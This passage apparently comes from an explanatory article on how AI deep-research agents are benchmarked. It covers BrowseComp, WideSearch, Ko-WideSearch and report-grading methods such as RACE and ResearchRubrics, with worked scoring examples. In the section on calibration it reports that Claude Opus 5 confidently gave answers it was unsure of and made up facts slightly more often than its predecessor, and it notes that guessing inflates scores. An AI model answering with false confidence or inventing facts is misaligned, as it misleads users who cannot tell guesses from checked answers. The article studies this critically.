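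Google introduced the test in its December 2025 announcement, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, and reported a score of 66.1% for its own agent. All Things How, citing Anthropic's documents, reports F1 scores of 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Opus 4.7. The gap between the companies is probably smaller than it looks, because Google reports accuracy, which may count only fully correct answers, while F1 gives partial credit for a list with one item missing.

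### Scores in late 2026

BrowseComp has the most recent results. The main ones come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). For comparison, the table also includes Google's agent from December 2025 and a small open model from *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues.

| System | BrowseComp | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, team of ten agents | 93.6% | 1 million tokens per agent; pre-release version |
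| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Best result at any reasoning setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Search, page reader and code; budgets up to 10 million tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | Best result at any reasoning setting |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | Reported by both companies |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.2% | December 2025 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 44.6% | Open model with 4 billion parameters |

BrowseComp no longer separates the leading models. A score near 91% on its 1,266 questions has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so the order of GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. Other tests still show large differences between the same models. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp, but on AutomationBench, a test of knowledge work, it scored 41.4% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%.

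The amount of computing used now affects scores more than the choice among the top three models. Anthropic let Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens on a question, and the harness condensed the history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. Ten copies working together scored 3.1 points more than the best single agent in the same experiment and took about a sixth of the time, but cost more. OpenAI doesn't give a token budget for its scores, so we can't use them to compare how efficiently the two companies' models search.

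BrowseComp is still informative for lower-scoring models. DR-Tulu2-4B is far from the ceiling, and so was DeepSeek V4 Pro in experiments by Wu and colleagues, even with helpers. The test can also reveal that a model has gotten worse at search while improving elsewhere. According to All Things How, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6, even though it was clearly better at coding.

Some developers have moved away from BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers neither in its section on search, and Google DeepMind leaves both out of its comparison table for Gemini 4. Neither company explains the choice there, but a test on which every leading model scores about 90% does little to show that a new one is better.

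### When a second answer fits

A question writer knows that Falk fits the clues but rarely knows that nobody else does. A rough calculation shows how large the risk can be. Suppose 5,000 people wrote television themes in that period. One in 20 wrote for a short-lived children's series, one in 50 studied the organ in a city of the right kind, and one in 100 later ran a bakery with a sibling. If these facts are independent, the expected number of composers who fit by coincidence is

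5,000 ÷ (20 × 50 × 100) = 0.05

so there is about a 5% chance that someone other than Falk fits too. Without the bakery clue, about five others would fit.

If each of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions had the same 5% chance of a second valid answer, about 63 would have one, and an agent that gave it would get no credit. The real rate could be much lower or higher. But even 2% would be more than the gap between the top three models' scores, and it would mean that no agent could gain all of the missing 9%.

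Adding clues makes it less likely that a question has more than one correct answer, but each new clue also gives the agent something else to search for. A writer who wants a question to be both hard and unambiguous needs clues that rule out many candidates but are still difficult to search for.

### Puzzles and ordinary requests

Someone who wanted to know who wrote a theme tune would normally search for the title. Some real requests do resemble the Falk question, such as identifying a half-remembered film or tracing a person from a few details. But they are a small part of what people ask for, and nobody has deliberately hidden the answer.

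Results reported so far give some reason to doubt that skill at puzzles carries over to other research. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.4% on BrowseComp but only about 49% on Vals AI's finance and legal questions. The comparison is loose because those questions also require calculation and professional judgement, and the legal ones allow no partial credit. Still, the ability to find obscure facts is evidently not enough to answer the questions an analyst or a lawyer would ask.

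Training may widen the gap, because developers now generate large numbers of disguised short-answer questions for reinforcement learning, so an agent can practise the form of the test extensively. Chen, Faria and colleagues argue that methods for producing such questions don't readily extend to research in other fields. They trained their model on general web questions, financial filings and scientific literature, and its average score across ten tests rose when they added science and again when they added finance. Varied practice seems to teach an agent something that it doesn't learn from disguised questions alone.

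### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Yu and colleagues point out that a correct answer may not come from valid reasoning. An agent that named Falk after confusing two cathedrals, or because it remembered an obituary from training and never checked the other clues, would get the same score as one that searched carefully.

Guessing can raise an agent's score substantially. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the questions and, on the rest, narrows the answer to four candidates and picks one at random. It will be right on about a quarter of those questions, which brings its score to 70%. The extra ten points are worth little to a user, who can't tell the guesses from the solutions.

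Some developers report pass@*N*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is correct. If an agent has a 30% chance of being right on each independent attempt, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But a user who runs it five times may get five different answers and still has to work out which one, if any, is right. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* mostly reports pass@1, which is closer to ordinary use.

Reading the trajectory shows whether the agent checked each clue, and later research on error types relies on such readings. This takes much more work than comparing two names, so most published scores don't include it.

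### Does the agent know when it has failed?

A wrong answer does less damage if the agent says it is unsure. Testers can ask the agent for a confidence figure with each answer and compare those figures with how often its answers are right. If an agent is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 35 right, which is 70%. It states 60% confidence on the other 50 and gets 25 right, which is 50%. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so its average calibration error is 15 points.

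Its confidence is still somewhat useful, because the answers it was surer of were right more often. AUROC measures this separately, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. The agent in the example scores 0.60.

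Princeton University's *Provider*, a results page for Google's models, has such figures for agents on GAIA as of June 2026, before Gemini 4:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The newer models' better calibration scores may mostly reflect their higher accuracy. If the calibration score is one minus the average error, as seems likely, an agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score is almost exactly equal to its accuracy. Its AUROC is also close to chance, so its confidence hardly helps a user find the one answer in five that is wrong. The two older models failed far more often, but their confidence was better at separating right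 answers from wrong ones. Four models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and AUROC is noisier when there are few wrong answers to compare.

An agent can also decline to answer, but the usual scoring discourages this because a wrong name and "not found" both score zero. Testers could change this by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining scores 0, an agent whose chance of being right is *p* can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering. Answering scores better than declining, on average, only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 0% with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1 and 75% with a penalty of 3.

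Anthropic's results on factual questions without web access show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. A test that counted only right answers would have ranked it above Mythos 5.

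Search might help, since an agent that has looked for evidence and found none has a good reason to decline to answer, but few studies have directly measured whether agents do so. In its general testing of Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. For the Falk question, an agent would serve the user better by naming the composer and adding that it couldn't confirm the bakery, but BrowseComp scores that answer no higher than the name alone.

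## Tests that ask for a complete table

Table tasks test whether an agent can finish a long job when it gets no sign that its list is complete, as with many DeepSearchQA questions. The best-known collection of these tasks is WideSearch. Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released it in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

### How people made the tasks

Each WideSearch task consists of a question and a list of column headings. The agent has to work out which items belong in the table and then fill in every column for each one. The 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, cover 18 topics.

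Most of the tables are much bigger than the university example, which has 64 cells. Only two of the 200 have fewer than 100 cells. English tables average 939 cells and Chinese ones 2,001, though a few tables with more than 5,000 cells raise these averages. One task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. Its reference answer has 533 rows.

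Wong and colleagues set six principles. Besides having a stable answer that no model can give from memory, a task must need many searches, consist of facts that a grader can check one by one, and rely only on public web pages. The collection as a whole must also cover many industries. The designers applied these principles in five stages:

1. Annotators chose promising questions from real user queries and rewrote the vague ones.
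2. An annotator researched each question exhaustively, compiled a reference answer, and logged the time, searches and pages it took.
3. The team put the question to several models without web access, and dropped it if any of them produced a complete and correct table.
4. They also dropped questions that had taken the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten pages.
5. They ran a commercial agent on each remaining task and compared the automatic score with one from human experts. If the two agreed less than 95%, they revised the task and tried again.

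The third stage fails to remove questions that a model can mostly answer from memory. A model that remembers 90% of a table still gives an incomplete answer, so the question stays in the test.

To measure human effort, the team had 30 people do 100 of the tasks. Two people did each task separately, and only the more accurate attempt counted. On average, the counted attempts took 2.33 hours and used 44 web pages. The average table across both languages has about 1,470 cells, so that is less than six seconds per cell and roughly 33 cells per page. People evidently copied most of the data in blocks from existing lists and looked up only some values one at a time.

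### Scoring a table

The grading software first checks that the agent has returned a readable table with the right columns, and gives a score of zero if it hasn't. It then matches the agent's rows to those of the reference answer using a key column, such as the university's name or the concert's date. Finally, it compares the cells, with a different rule for each type of column. Some cells have to match exactly, numbers can differ slightly, and dates can be in any format. A model judge compares names and descriptions that can be written in many ways.

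For both cells and rows, the harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (returned + expected)

Suppose an agent returns four columns for 14 of the 16 universities and gets one minimum grade wrong. It has returned 56 cells, and 55 of them are right.

| Unit | Correct | Returned | Expected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (item F1) | 55 | 56 | 64 | 98% | 86% | 110/120 = 0.92 |
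| Rows (row F1) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 93% | 81% | 26/30 = 0.87 |

The success rate for this task is 0.

A mistake in the key column lowers the score more. If the agent had written the wrong university's name instead of the wrong grade, the row would not have matched any row in the reference answer. All four of its cells would have counted as wrong, and item F1 would have dropped to 104/120, or 0.87.

Item F1 can also be high for a useless table. The country, university and alliance columns here are easy to fill. An agent that gets those three right and all sixteen grades wrong still has 48 of 64 cells right, for an item F1 of 0.75. Its row F1 is 0, which better reflects how useful the table is to the student.

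Wong and colleagues compared their automatic grading with human grading on 200 responses, and the two agreed 98% of the time. That is accurate enough for item F1 but less reassuring for the success rate, because one grading error among several hundred cells makes a perfect table count as a failure.

### The first results, from 2025

Wong and colleagues tested seven models, each working alone and then as a lead agent with helpers. These are the averages over four runs for four of them:

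| Model | Success rate, alone | Success rate, with helpers | Item F1, alone | Item F1, with helpers | Searches per task, alone | Searches per task, with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 52.6% | 57.3% | 13 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 62.2% | 8 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 2.0% | 51.0% | 57.4% | 7 | 21 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 11 | 29 |

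Wong and colleagues reported a best success rate of 5.1% in the 2025 preprint and 7% in the version published at ICLR. Helpers improved item F1 for all seven models, but the teams also ran about two to four times as many searches, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing up the work rather than searching more.

Recall was lower than precision for every model. Working alone, o3 had an item precision of 63% and a recall of 50%, so it left out more than it got wrong. The agents also read far less than people. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4 opened between three and four pages per task, compared with 44 for a person, although it could also read the summaries in its search results.

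People found the tasks hard too. Ten people each attempted two questions, with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. They produced perfect tables for 20% of the questions, with a row F1 of 69.2% and an item F1 of 82.4%. Wong and colleagues say that several people who check each other's work can get close to 100%. They don't describe a separate experiment to support this, and their reference answers came from the same kind of cross-checking, so the claim is partly true by construction.

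### One year later

By August 2026, a single model with a search tool was scoring about as well as one person. *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (2026) compares four models with four search engines. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest item F1, 84.0%, using Perplexity's search engine and up to 25 rounds of searching. It completed 21 of 100 tables perfectly and averaged $0.83 and 2.3 minutes per question. GPT-5.6 Luna had an item F1 of 83.4% and completed 22 tables perfectly, at an average cost of $0.17 per question.

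| | Item F1 | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 2025 | 82.4% | 20% (4 of 20) | 2.33 hours, from the larger study |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 84.0% | 21% (21 of 100) | 2.3 minutes |

The speed difference is about sixtyfold, too large for any plausible flaw in the comparison to reverse. The accuracy figures are much less certain. With only 20 questions, the human success rate could be from about 8% to 42%, and the range for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14% to 30%.

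OpenRouter's leading run also used only 100 of the 200 questions, and the mix of languages matters a lot. In 2025, o3 working alone completed 7.0% of the English tables but only 2.0% of the Chinese ones. Wong and colleagues also put all 200 tasks and reference tables online, so a model released in 2026 may have trained on some of them or may find them while searching.

OpenRouter's agents were also limited to excerpts from search results and could not open full pages or run code, so a full deep research agent might well do better.

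OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in the results, because it gains if customers conclude that more search is worth paying for. It sells access to AI models, and according to its *Live Web Search Benchmarks*, customers can choose Exa, Parallel and Perplexity as search engines through the same service. However, it publishes its results as an open dataset, so others can check the comparisons.

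This evidence suggests that a good model in 2026 roughly matches one careful person on these tables, but it doesn't show that the model is better.

Complete tables are also harder for these models than other search tasks. OpenRouter recorded 89.0% on BrowseComp that month and counted 574 of 745 answers on DeepSearchQA as complete, or 77%. Claude Opus 5 was the best model on both tests, but it had the lowest item F1 of the four models on WideSearch, 68.2%, when using the same search engine and budget as GPT-5.6 Sol.

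### How errors add up, and why they cluster

An item F1 of 84% alongside a success rate of 21% may look like a contradiction. The usual explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a table has *n* cells and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(whole table right) = *p*ⁿ

At 99% accuracy per cell, the chance is about 53% for the university table, but for an English table of average size it is 0.99⁹³⁹, or about 1 in 12,500. To have an even chance of completing that table, the agent needs

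*p* = 0.5^(1/939) ≈ 0.9993

or about one error in every 1,350 cells.

This explains why near-perfect tables are rare, but it predicts far fewer perfect ones than testers see. Item F1 can serve as a rough substitute for accuracy per cell, though it also reflects missing cells. At 84% per cell, the chance of completing even the 64-cell table would be about 1 in 70,000. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about one table in five, and most WideSearch tables are much larger.

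The model's assumption of independence must therefore be wrong. Errors and correct answers both come in groups. An agent that overlooks a university misses that university's whole row. One that misunderstands a heading gets a whole column wrong, and one that finds a complete list on an official page gets hundreds of cells right at once.

Suppose, then, that a table depends on 44 pages, the number that people consulted, and that the agent handles each page either perfectly or badly. At 84% per page, the chance of a perfect table is 0.84⁴⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. That is still far below 21%, so the tasks must also differ a great deal in how hard they are for the agent.

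Two agents can complete nearly the same share of tables perfectly while one does much worse on the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 84.0% overall. If 21 of its 100 tables were perfect, the other 79 must have averaged about 80%. Claude Opus 5 completed almost the same share, 20.2%, but its remaining tables averaged only about 60%. Its lower average could reflect long omissions, or a number of unreadable tables that scored zero.

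### What another attempt buys

The simplest remedy is to run the agent several times. In 2025, o3 working alone averaged a 4.5% success rate, but it completed 9.0% of the tables at least once in four attempts. Its item F1 rose from an average of 52.6% to 62.3% when only the best attempt at each task counted.

If every task had the same 4.5% chance of success, four attempts at each would have solved about 17% of them. The actual figure was roughly half that, because the agent tended to succeed repeatedly at the same tasks.

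Wong and colleagues gave Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each table. Its best item F1 reached almost 80%, but it completed fewer than 20% of the tables even once. If it had the same 1.1% chance of completing any table on each attempt, it would have completed about three quarters of them in 128 attempts, so most tables were evidently too hard for it however often it tried.

An ordinary user cannot get even these gains, because they have no reference answer for picking the best attempt. The same is true of pass@*N* on hidden-fact tasks.

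### What more searching buys

OpenRouter limited how many rounds of searching a model could do before it had to answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, item F1 rose at every step for all four search engines:

| Search engine | 1 round: item F1 / complete tables | 5 rounds | 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 79.8% / 13.0% | 81.4% / 18.0% | 84.0% / 21.0% |
| OpenAI's own | 76.9% / 13.0% | 78.4% / 17.0% | 81.8% / 16.0% |
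| Parallel | 77.4% / 13.0% | 77.8% / 13.5% | 80.6% / 16.5% |
| Exa | 68.2% / 8.5% | 74.4% / 11.6% | 77.4% / 11.6% |

With Perplexity, going from 1 round to 25 raised item F1 by only four points but raised the share of complete tables from 13% to 21%. A few missing cells barely lower the average, but they still make a table incomplete. The cost per question roughly tripled, from $0.26 to $0.83, while the average time increased only from 1.9 to 2.3 minutes. The figures for complete tables are noisy, though, and with OpenAI's own search engine the share fell from 17% to 16% between 5 and 25 rounds.

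A model can fill in a surprising amount of a table after one round of searching. This is probably due partly to long search excerpts and partly to the model's memory, since the questions are public and the third stage of WideSearch's quality control removed only those that a model could answer completely. A run without searching would help separate the two effects.

One of OpenRouter's examples shows how a short search can leave a table incomplete. The agent had to list the abortion clinics operating near an address in Fresno, California, in 2024, with their counties, addresses, phone numbers and Saturday hours. After one round, it returned three of the six clinics and got one clinic's Saturday hours wrong. Of its 15 cells, 14 were right, a precision of 93%, but the reference answer had 30 cells, so recall was 47% and item F1 was 62%. Someone looking only at the table would have little reason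 to suspect that three clinics were missing.

### What helpers buy

*SearchOS-V1* (2026) compares single agents and teams more fairly than the 2025 results do, because every system ran on the same model, GLM-5. Its figures are the best of three runs, so a user should expect lower scores from a single run.

| System | Design | Item precision | Item recall | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent | 82.9% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
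| Plan-and-Solve | One agent that plans first | 83.8% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| Web2BigTable | Team | 78.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Table-as-Search | Team | 82.4% | 73.5% | 75.4% |
| A-MapReduce | Team | 83.1% | 74.2% | 76.0% |
| SearchOS | Team with a shared record of gaps | 83.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

Using a team of agents does not guarantee a much better score than using one. Web2BigTable scored lower than the single agent that planned first, and A-MapReduce beat that agent by less than a point. *A-MapReduce* (2026) describes a manager that divides the table into batches for search agents, which can only search and read pages.

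SearchOS did better mainly because it found more of the missing cells. Its software keeps a map of the table outside the model's history and marks a cell as filled only when a passage from a web page supports the value. It then sends helpers to the remaining gaps. If several steps produce neither a newly filled cell nor new evidence, it prompts the agent to change its approach. SearchOS's precision was only one point higher than ReAct's, but its recall was more than nine points higher. Recall was still lower than precision, as it had been in 2025.

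How a team divides the work also matters. *Web2BigTable* (2026) gives the Taylor Swift question as an example. When the lead agent split the task by years, one helper had to cover 2019 to 2023, which included much of the very long Eras Tour, and the team found 234 rows out of 534. When the lead agent instead split the task by tour, divided the Eras Tour by region and assigned one helper to look for gaps, the team returned 556 rows and reached a row F1 of 93.8%. Across the whole test, the paper reports a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 7.0% when the lead agent had not learned how to split tasks.

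The 38.5% would be the highest success rate discussed here, and well above that of one person, but there are reasons to doubt it. The system learned its methods from 20 questions that its developers made by altering the details of WideSearch tasks, so it had practised on questions similar to those in the test. Some of the paper's figures are also impossible under the usual definition of item F1. It reports an item F1 of 71.3% for a single agent that produced only 81 rows on the Taylor Swift question. Even if every cell in those rows were right, item F1 could not exceed 2 × 81 ÷ (81 + 534), or 26%. And when the developers of SearchOS ran the system with a different model, its item F1 was 73.8% at best, compared with the 80.1% average in the original paper.

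Smaller models can also benefit from helpers. *WideSeek-R1* trained a model with 4 billion parameters to work as both lead agent and helper, and the model's results kept improving as the number of helpers grew.

### What cross-checking could buy

Combining several tables is much more likely to produce a perfect one than choosing the best of them. If a careful person gets 2% of cells wrong, they would almost never complete a 939-cell table without an error. If two such people fill in the table separately and settle every disagreement correctly, an error survives only where both are wrong about the same cell. That happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, so the chance of a perfect table rises to about 69%. With three people, it is about 99%.

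A group could therefore plausibly come close to 100% when one person manages 20%. But the calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently and that someone can always tell which of two conflicting values is right.

Agents are less likely to meet the first condition, because four copies of one model using the same search engine will tend to misread the same page and miss the same obscure item. *Web2BigTable* has some evidence on shared work. Its success rate fell from 38.5% to 27.5% when helpers could no longer see each other's findings, but the same doubts apply to those figures. The helpers also mostly worked on different parts of a table, so this tested coordination more than independent checking.

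### A Korean test of the same kind

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty AI models on 228 tables from Korean sources. For example, one task is to list every low-cost airline flying in Korea, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and fleet size. The average table has about 64 cells, not counting the names that identify each row, so most are far smaller than those in WideSearch.

The results follow a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on listing the right items, but its row F1 was only 53.7% and it completed 19.3% of the tables. Jeong calls the first figure "Item-F1", but it covers only the row names, not the other cells, so it isn't comparable with item F1 in WideSearch. In the rows GPT-5.5 found, about 74% of the other cells were right. If those errors were independent, it would complete fewer than one table in a hundred million, so errors cluster on this test too.

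Omissions were less of a problem. In a closer analysis of three models, Jeong found that precision and recall for listing the items were about equal, at 85% and 86% for GPT-5.5. The tables have a median of 14 to 21 rows, depending on the difficulty level, so an agent has fewer chances to lose track of its progress. The most common error was a wrong value in a row that the agent correctly included.

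Jeong also concludes that larger sets were not harder, because row F1 was 35.4% for tables of 8 to 15 rows and 35.0% for those with more than 30. But row F1 measures how often an agent gets a typical row right, which has no reason to change just because a table has more rows. The chance of getting every row right would still fall as the table grows. Tables with more columns were harder, since a row counts only if all its cells are right. The hardest tables had a median of seven columns, against three in the easiest, and also required combinations, such as each province's winner in each of two elections. GPT-5.4-mini's row F1 fell from 42.6% on the easiest tables to 18.8% on the hardest.

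Models that searched more did not necessarily produce better tables. Qwen3.6 averaged 66 tool calls per table and had a row F1 of 16%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 33 calls and scored 54%. This doesn't conflict with OpenRouter's results, which compare a model with itself under different limits. Extra searches can help a capable model, but a weaker one may search a lot because it isn't making progress.

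Ko-WideSearch's reference tables may have errors, a weakness that WideSearch mostly avoids. An AI agent compiled the tables, other agents checked them, and a native speaker reviewed only a sample. A table entered the test only if a second agent produced nearly the same list of items, but both agents could have missed the same item. Some submitted tables that are marked as failures may therefore be correct.

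### Whether all-or-nothing scoring is fair

The success rate gives the same score to an agent that gets 4,999 of 5,000 facts right and one that returns nothing. Wong and colleagues still use it as their main measure because these tasks are meant to produce a complete and accurate collection. That standard is reasonable for some users, such as a lawyer who must not miss the one case that overruled the others.

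However, the success rate has serious faults as a way to compare agents. It depends heavily on the size of the tables, so a tester could raise it by choosing smaller tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99.9% of cells right would fill in 94% of 64-cell tables without a mistake, but less than 1% of 5,000-cell tables. Also, if a large reference table contains even one error, an agent that gets everything right fails.

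The success rate also separates agents poorly when most of them are near zero, and it can rank an agent above one that does better overall. In Jeong's results, Solar-Open-2-preview completed 9.7% of the tables and GPT-5.4-mini completed 5.7%, but GPT-5.4-mini had a row F1 of 33.3% and Solar only 24.4%. Solar had completed a few short tables perfectly and failed badly on many others. Jeong therefore ranks agents by row F1 and reports the success rate alongside it.

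Strict matching of individual cells is a smaller problem. Jeong had a model recheck cells that the software had marked wrong, to allow for differences in spelling or in how precisely a place was named. This raised row F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points for the nine models with published corrections, so most of the missing rows contained real errors.

Row F1 is the better measure for ranking agents because it gives credit for usable records and isn't inflated by easy columns. The success rate is still worth reporting because it measures how often someone could use the table without correcting it. For the best agents in OpenRouter's runs, this was about one time in five, but users would still have to check every table because they don't know which ones are correct.

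## Tests that ask for a written report

A grader can compare two tables cell by cell, but two good reports on the same question may hardly have a sentence in common. If the question is whether a small airport affects its region, one report might rely on employment figures from similar airports and another on what happened to a town whose airport closed. Both could be accurate and useful. If testers scored reports by how closely they matched an expert's, they would penalise an agent for finding evidence that the expert had missed.

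To grade a written report, testers usually either have a model judge compare it with another report on the same question or check it against a rubric.

### Scoring one report against another

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) based *DeepResearch Bench* on 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A model picked out 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report, and sorted them into 22 fields. Experienced specialists then wrote 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, spread across the fields in roughly the same proportions as those queries. The subjects therefore reflect what people ask about, though the questions are meant to be very hard.

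Their scoring method, RACE, has four steps:

1. A model judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights.
2. Within each of these dimensions, the judge writes criteria for this particular task and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the agent's report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
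4. The software combines the weighted scores into one total for each report.

The final score is

score = *S*(agent) ÷ (*S*(agent) + *S*(reference))

and the published figures multiply it by 100. Du and colleagues added the reference report because judges that read a report on its own tended to give everything high marks.

A score of 50 means the two reports are equally good. If the reference report's total is 8 out of 10, an agent's report scores 50 with a total of 8, 43 with a total of 6, and only 56 with a perfect 10. To score 67, an agent would need twice the reference report's total.

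The reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Google's deep research agent. The same product led the 2025 results with 48.9, followed by OpenAI's with 47.0, Perplexity's with 42.3 and xAI's with 40.2. An agent compared with its own earlier work should score close to 50. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misread the scale in *ResearchRubrics* when they cite the scores below 50 as a sign of fundamental limits in these systems.

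Scores have since passed 50. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, reported a score of 55.25 for its system in September 2026, 0.30 points more than the best of three rival products. That score means the system's total was about 23% higher than the reference report's. If the judge gives the reference reports around 8 out of 10, the system's reports are already close to the maximum of 10.

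### Counting the citations that hold up

Du and colleagues built a second method, FACT, to check whether a report's sources support it, because RACE does not. A model extracts each factual statement and the web address cited for it, then merges duplicates. A page reader fetches each cited page, and the model decides whether the page's text supports the statement.

This produces two figures. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs that the page supports, and effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per report. If the airport report makes 40 distinct cited claims and the pages support 32, it has 80% citation accuracy and 32 effective citations. Agents can rank differently on the two figures. In 2025 Google's agent averaged 111 effective citations and Perplexity's averaged 31, but Perplexity's had higher citation accuracy.

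FACT ignores statements without a citation, and it tests whether a page supports a claim rather than whether the page is right.

### Agreement with experts

To test RACE, Du and colleagues had three experts score each of 200 reports that four agents had written for the 50 Chinese tasks. They then measured how often RACE and the experts preferred the same report in a pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

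| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A judge simply asked for a score | 58.9% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
| One expert with another | 68.4% |
| Full RACE | 71.3% |

RACE agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, but this does not make it a better judge than they are. Suppose that most experts would prefer the same report in each pair, and that each expert independently picks that report 80% of the time. Two experts would then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a judge that always picked the majority's preferred report would agree with any one expert 80% of the time. On these assumptions, RACE's 71.3% agreement with experts means that it picks the majority's preferred report about 85% of the time.

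Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.5% between the agents' average RACE scores and their average scores from experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only four agents, and the judge that was simply asked for a score also reached 98.9%.

The judge in these experiments was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google announced it would withdraw in June 2026. According to the project page of *DeepResearch Bench*, the team tested three replacements on the same 200 reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.0%. The team chose GPT-5.5. With 300 pairs of reports, the margin of error is about five points, so the order of the three models could easily be due to chance.

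All three had correlations of between 87% and 90% with the experts' average scores, lower than the old judge's. The team put results from the two judges on separate leaderboards and planned to rescore the systems in the original paper. A score of 49 from 2025 and one of 55 from late 2026 therefore come from different agents and different judges, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

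### Criteria that people write

In RACE, a model writes the criteria, another model's report serves as the reference, and a model scores the reports. Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, object that this is circular. In their own test, ResearchRubrics, people wrote all 2,593 criteria. The test has 101 questions, on subjects from business planning to consumer purchases, and took more than 2,800 hours to build.

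Three people worked on every question. The first drafted it along with its criteria, the second sent the draft back until it was good enough, and the third made final changes. For a question about whether social media has done society more good than harm, a rough draft of one criterion checked whether the answer talked about "different stuff like politics", while the final version requires the answer to cover at least five areas of society. Sharma and colleagues call these writers experts, meaning people with a strong technical background who are good at designing tasks. The writers knew their subjects but were not necessarily specialists in them.

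Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, mark essential matters, and negative weights penalise faults. A model judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (*m* = 1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is

*S* = Σ *w* × *m* ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Three of the criteria for the social media question are covering at least five areas of society (+5), covering at least one policy response (+3), and making sweeping claims about mental health without citations (−4). On these three alone, a report that meets the first, misses the second and partly meets the third scores (5 + 0 − 2) ÷ 8, or 37.5%, where 8 is the sum of the positive weights. Sharma and colleagues also use a binary version, which counts "partly" as "not at all". The same report then scores 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, because it loses no points for the uncited claims.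 Most criteria are positive, though, so binary scoring usually lowers the result.

With partial credit, Google's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without it, they scored 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. The agents most often missed requirements that the question did not state. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment would expect to read about side effects without asking for them. Such implicit criteria were 39% of all criteria and 45% to 49% of the failures in an average task, so agents failed them only somewhat more often than the rest. Questions that needed longer chains of reasoning were also harder, though Google's score fell only from 71.9% on questions with the shortest chains to 66.1% on those with the longest.

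Sharma and colleagues conclude that progress would require new architectures rather than gradual refinement. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reports a score of 79.83% for Meituan's system, whose agents plan the report together and write its sections in parallel. The best of the three rival products scored 74.2%, so ordinary commercial agents had also improved. Some of Meituan's gain may come from familiarity with the test's format, since the company trained its model on research tasks with similar rubrics.

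A percentage of criteria met means little unless the reader knows how demanding the criteria are. The same Meituan system scored 51.35% on DeepResearch Bench II. This follow-up to DeepResearch Bench has 9,430 yes-or-no criteria taken from articles by experts.

### Requests from life and work

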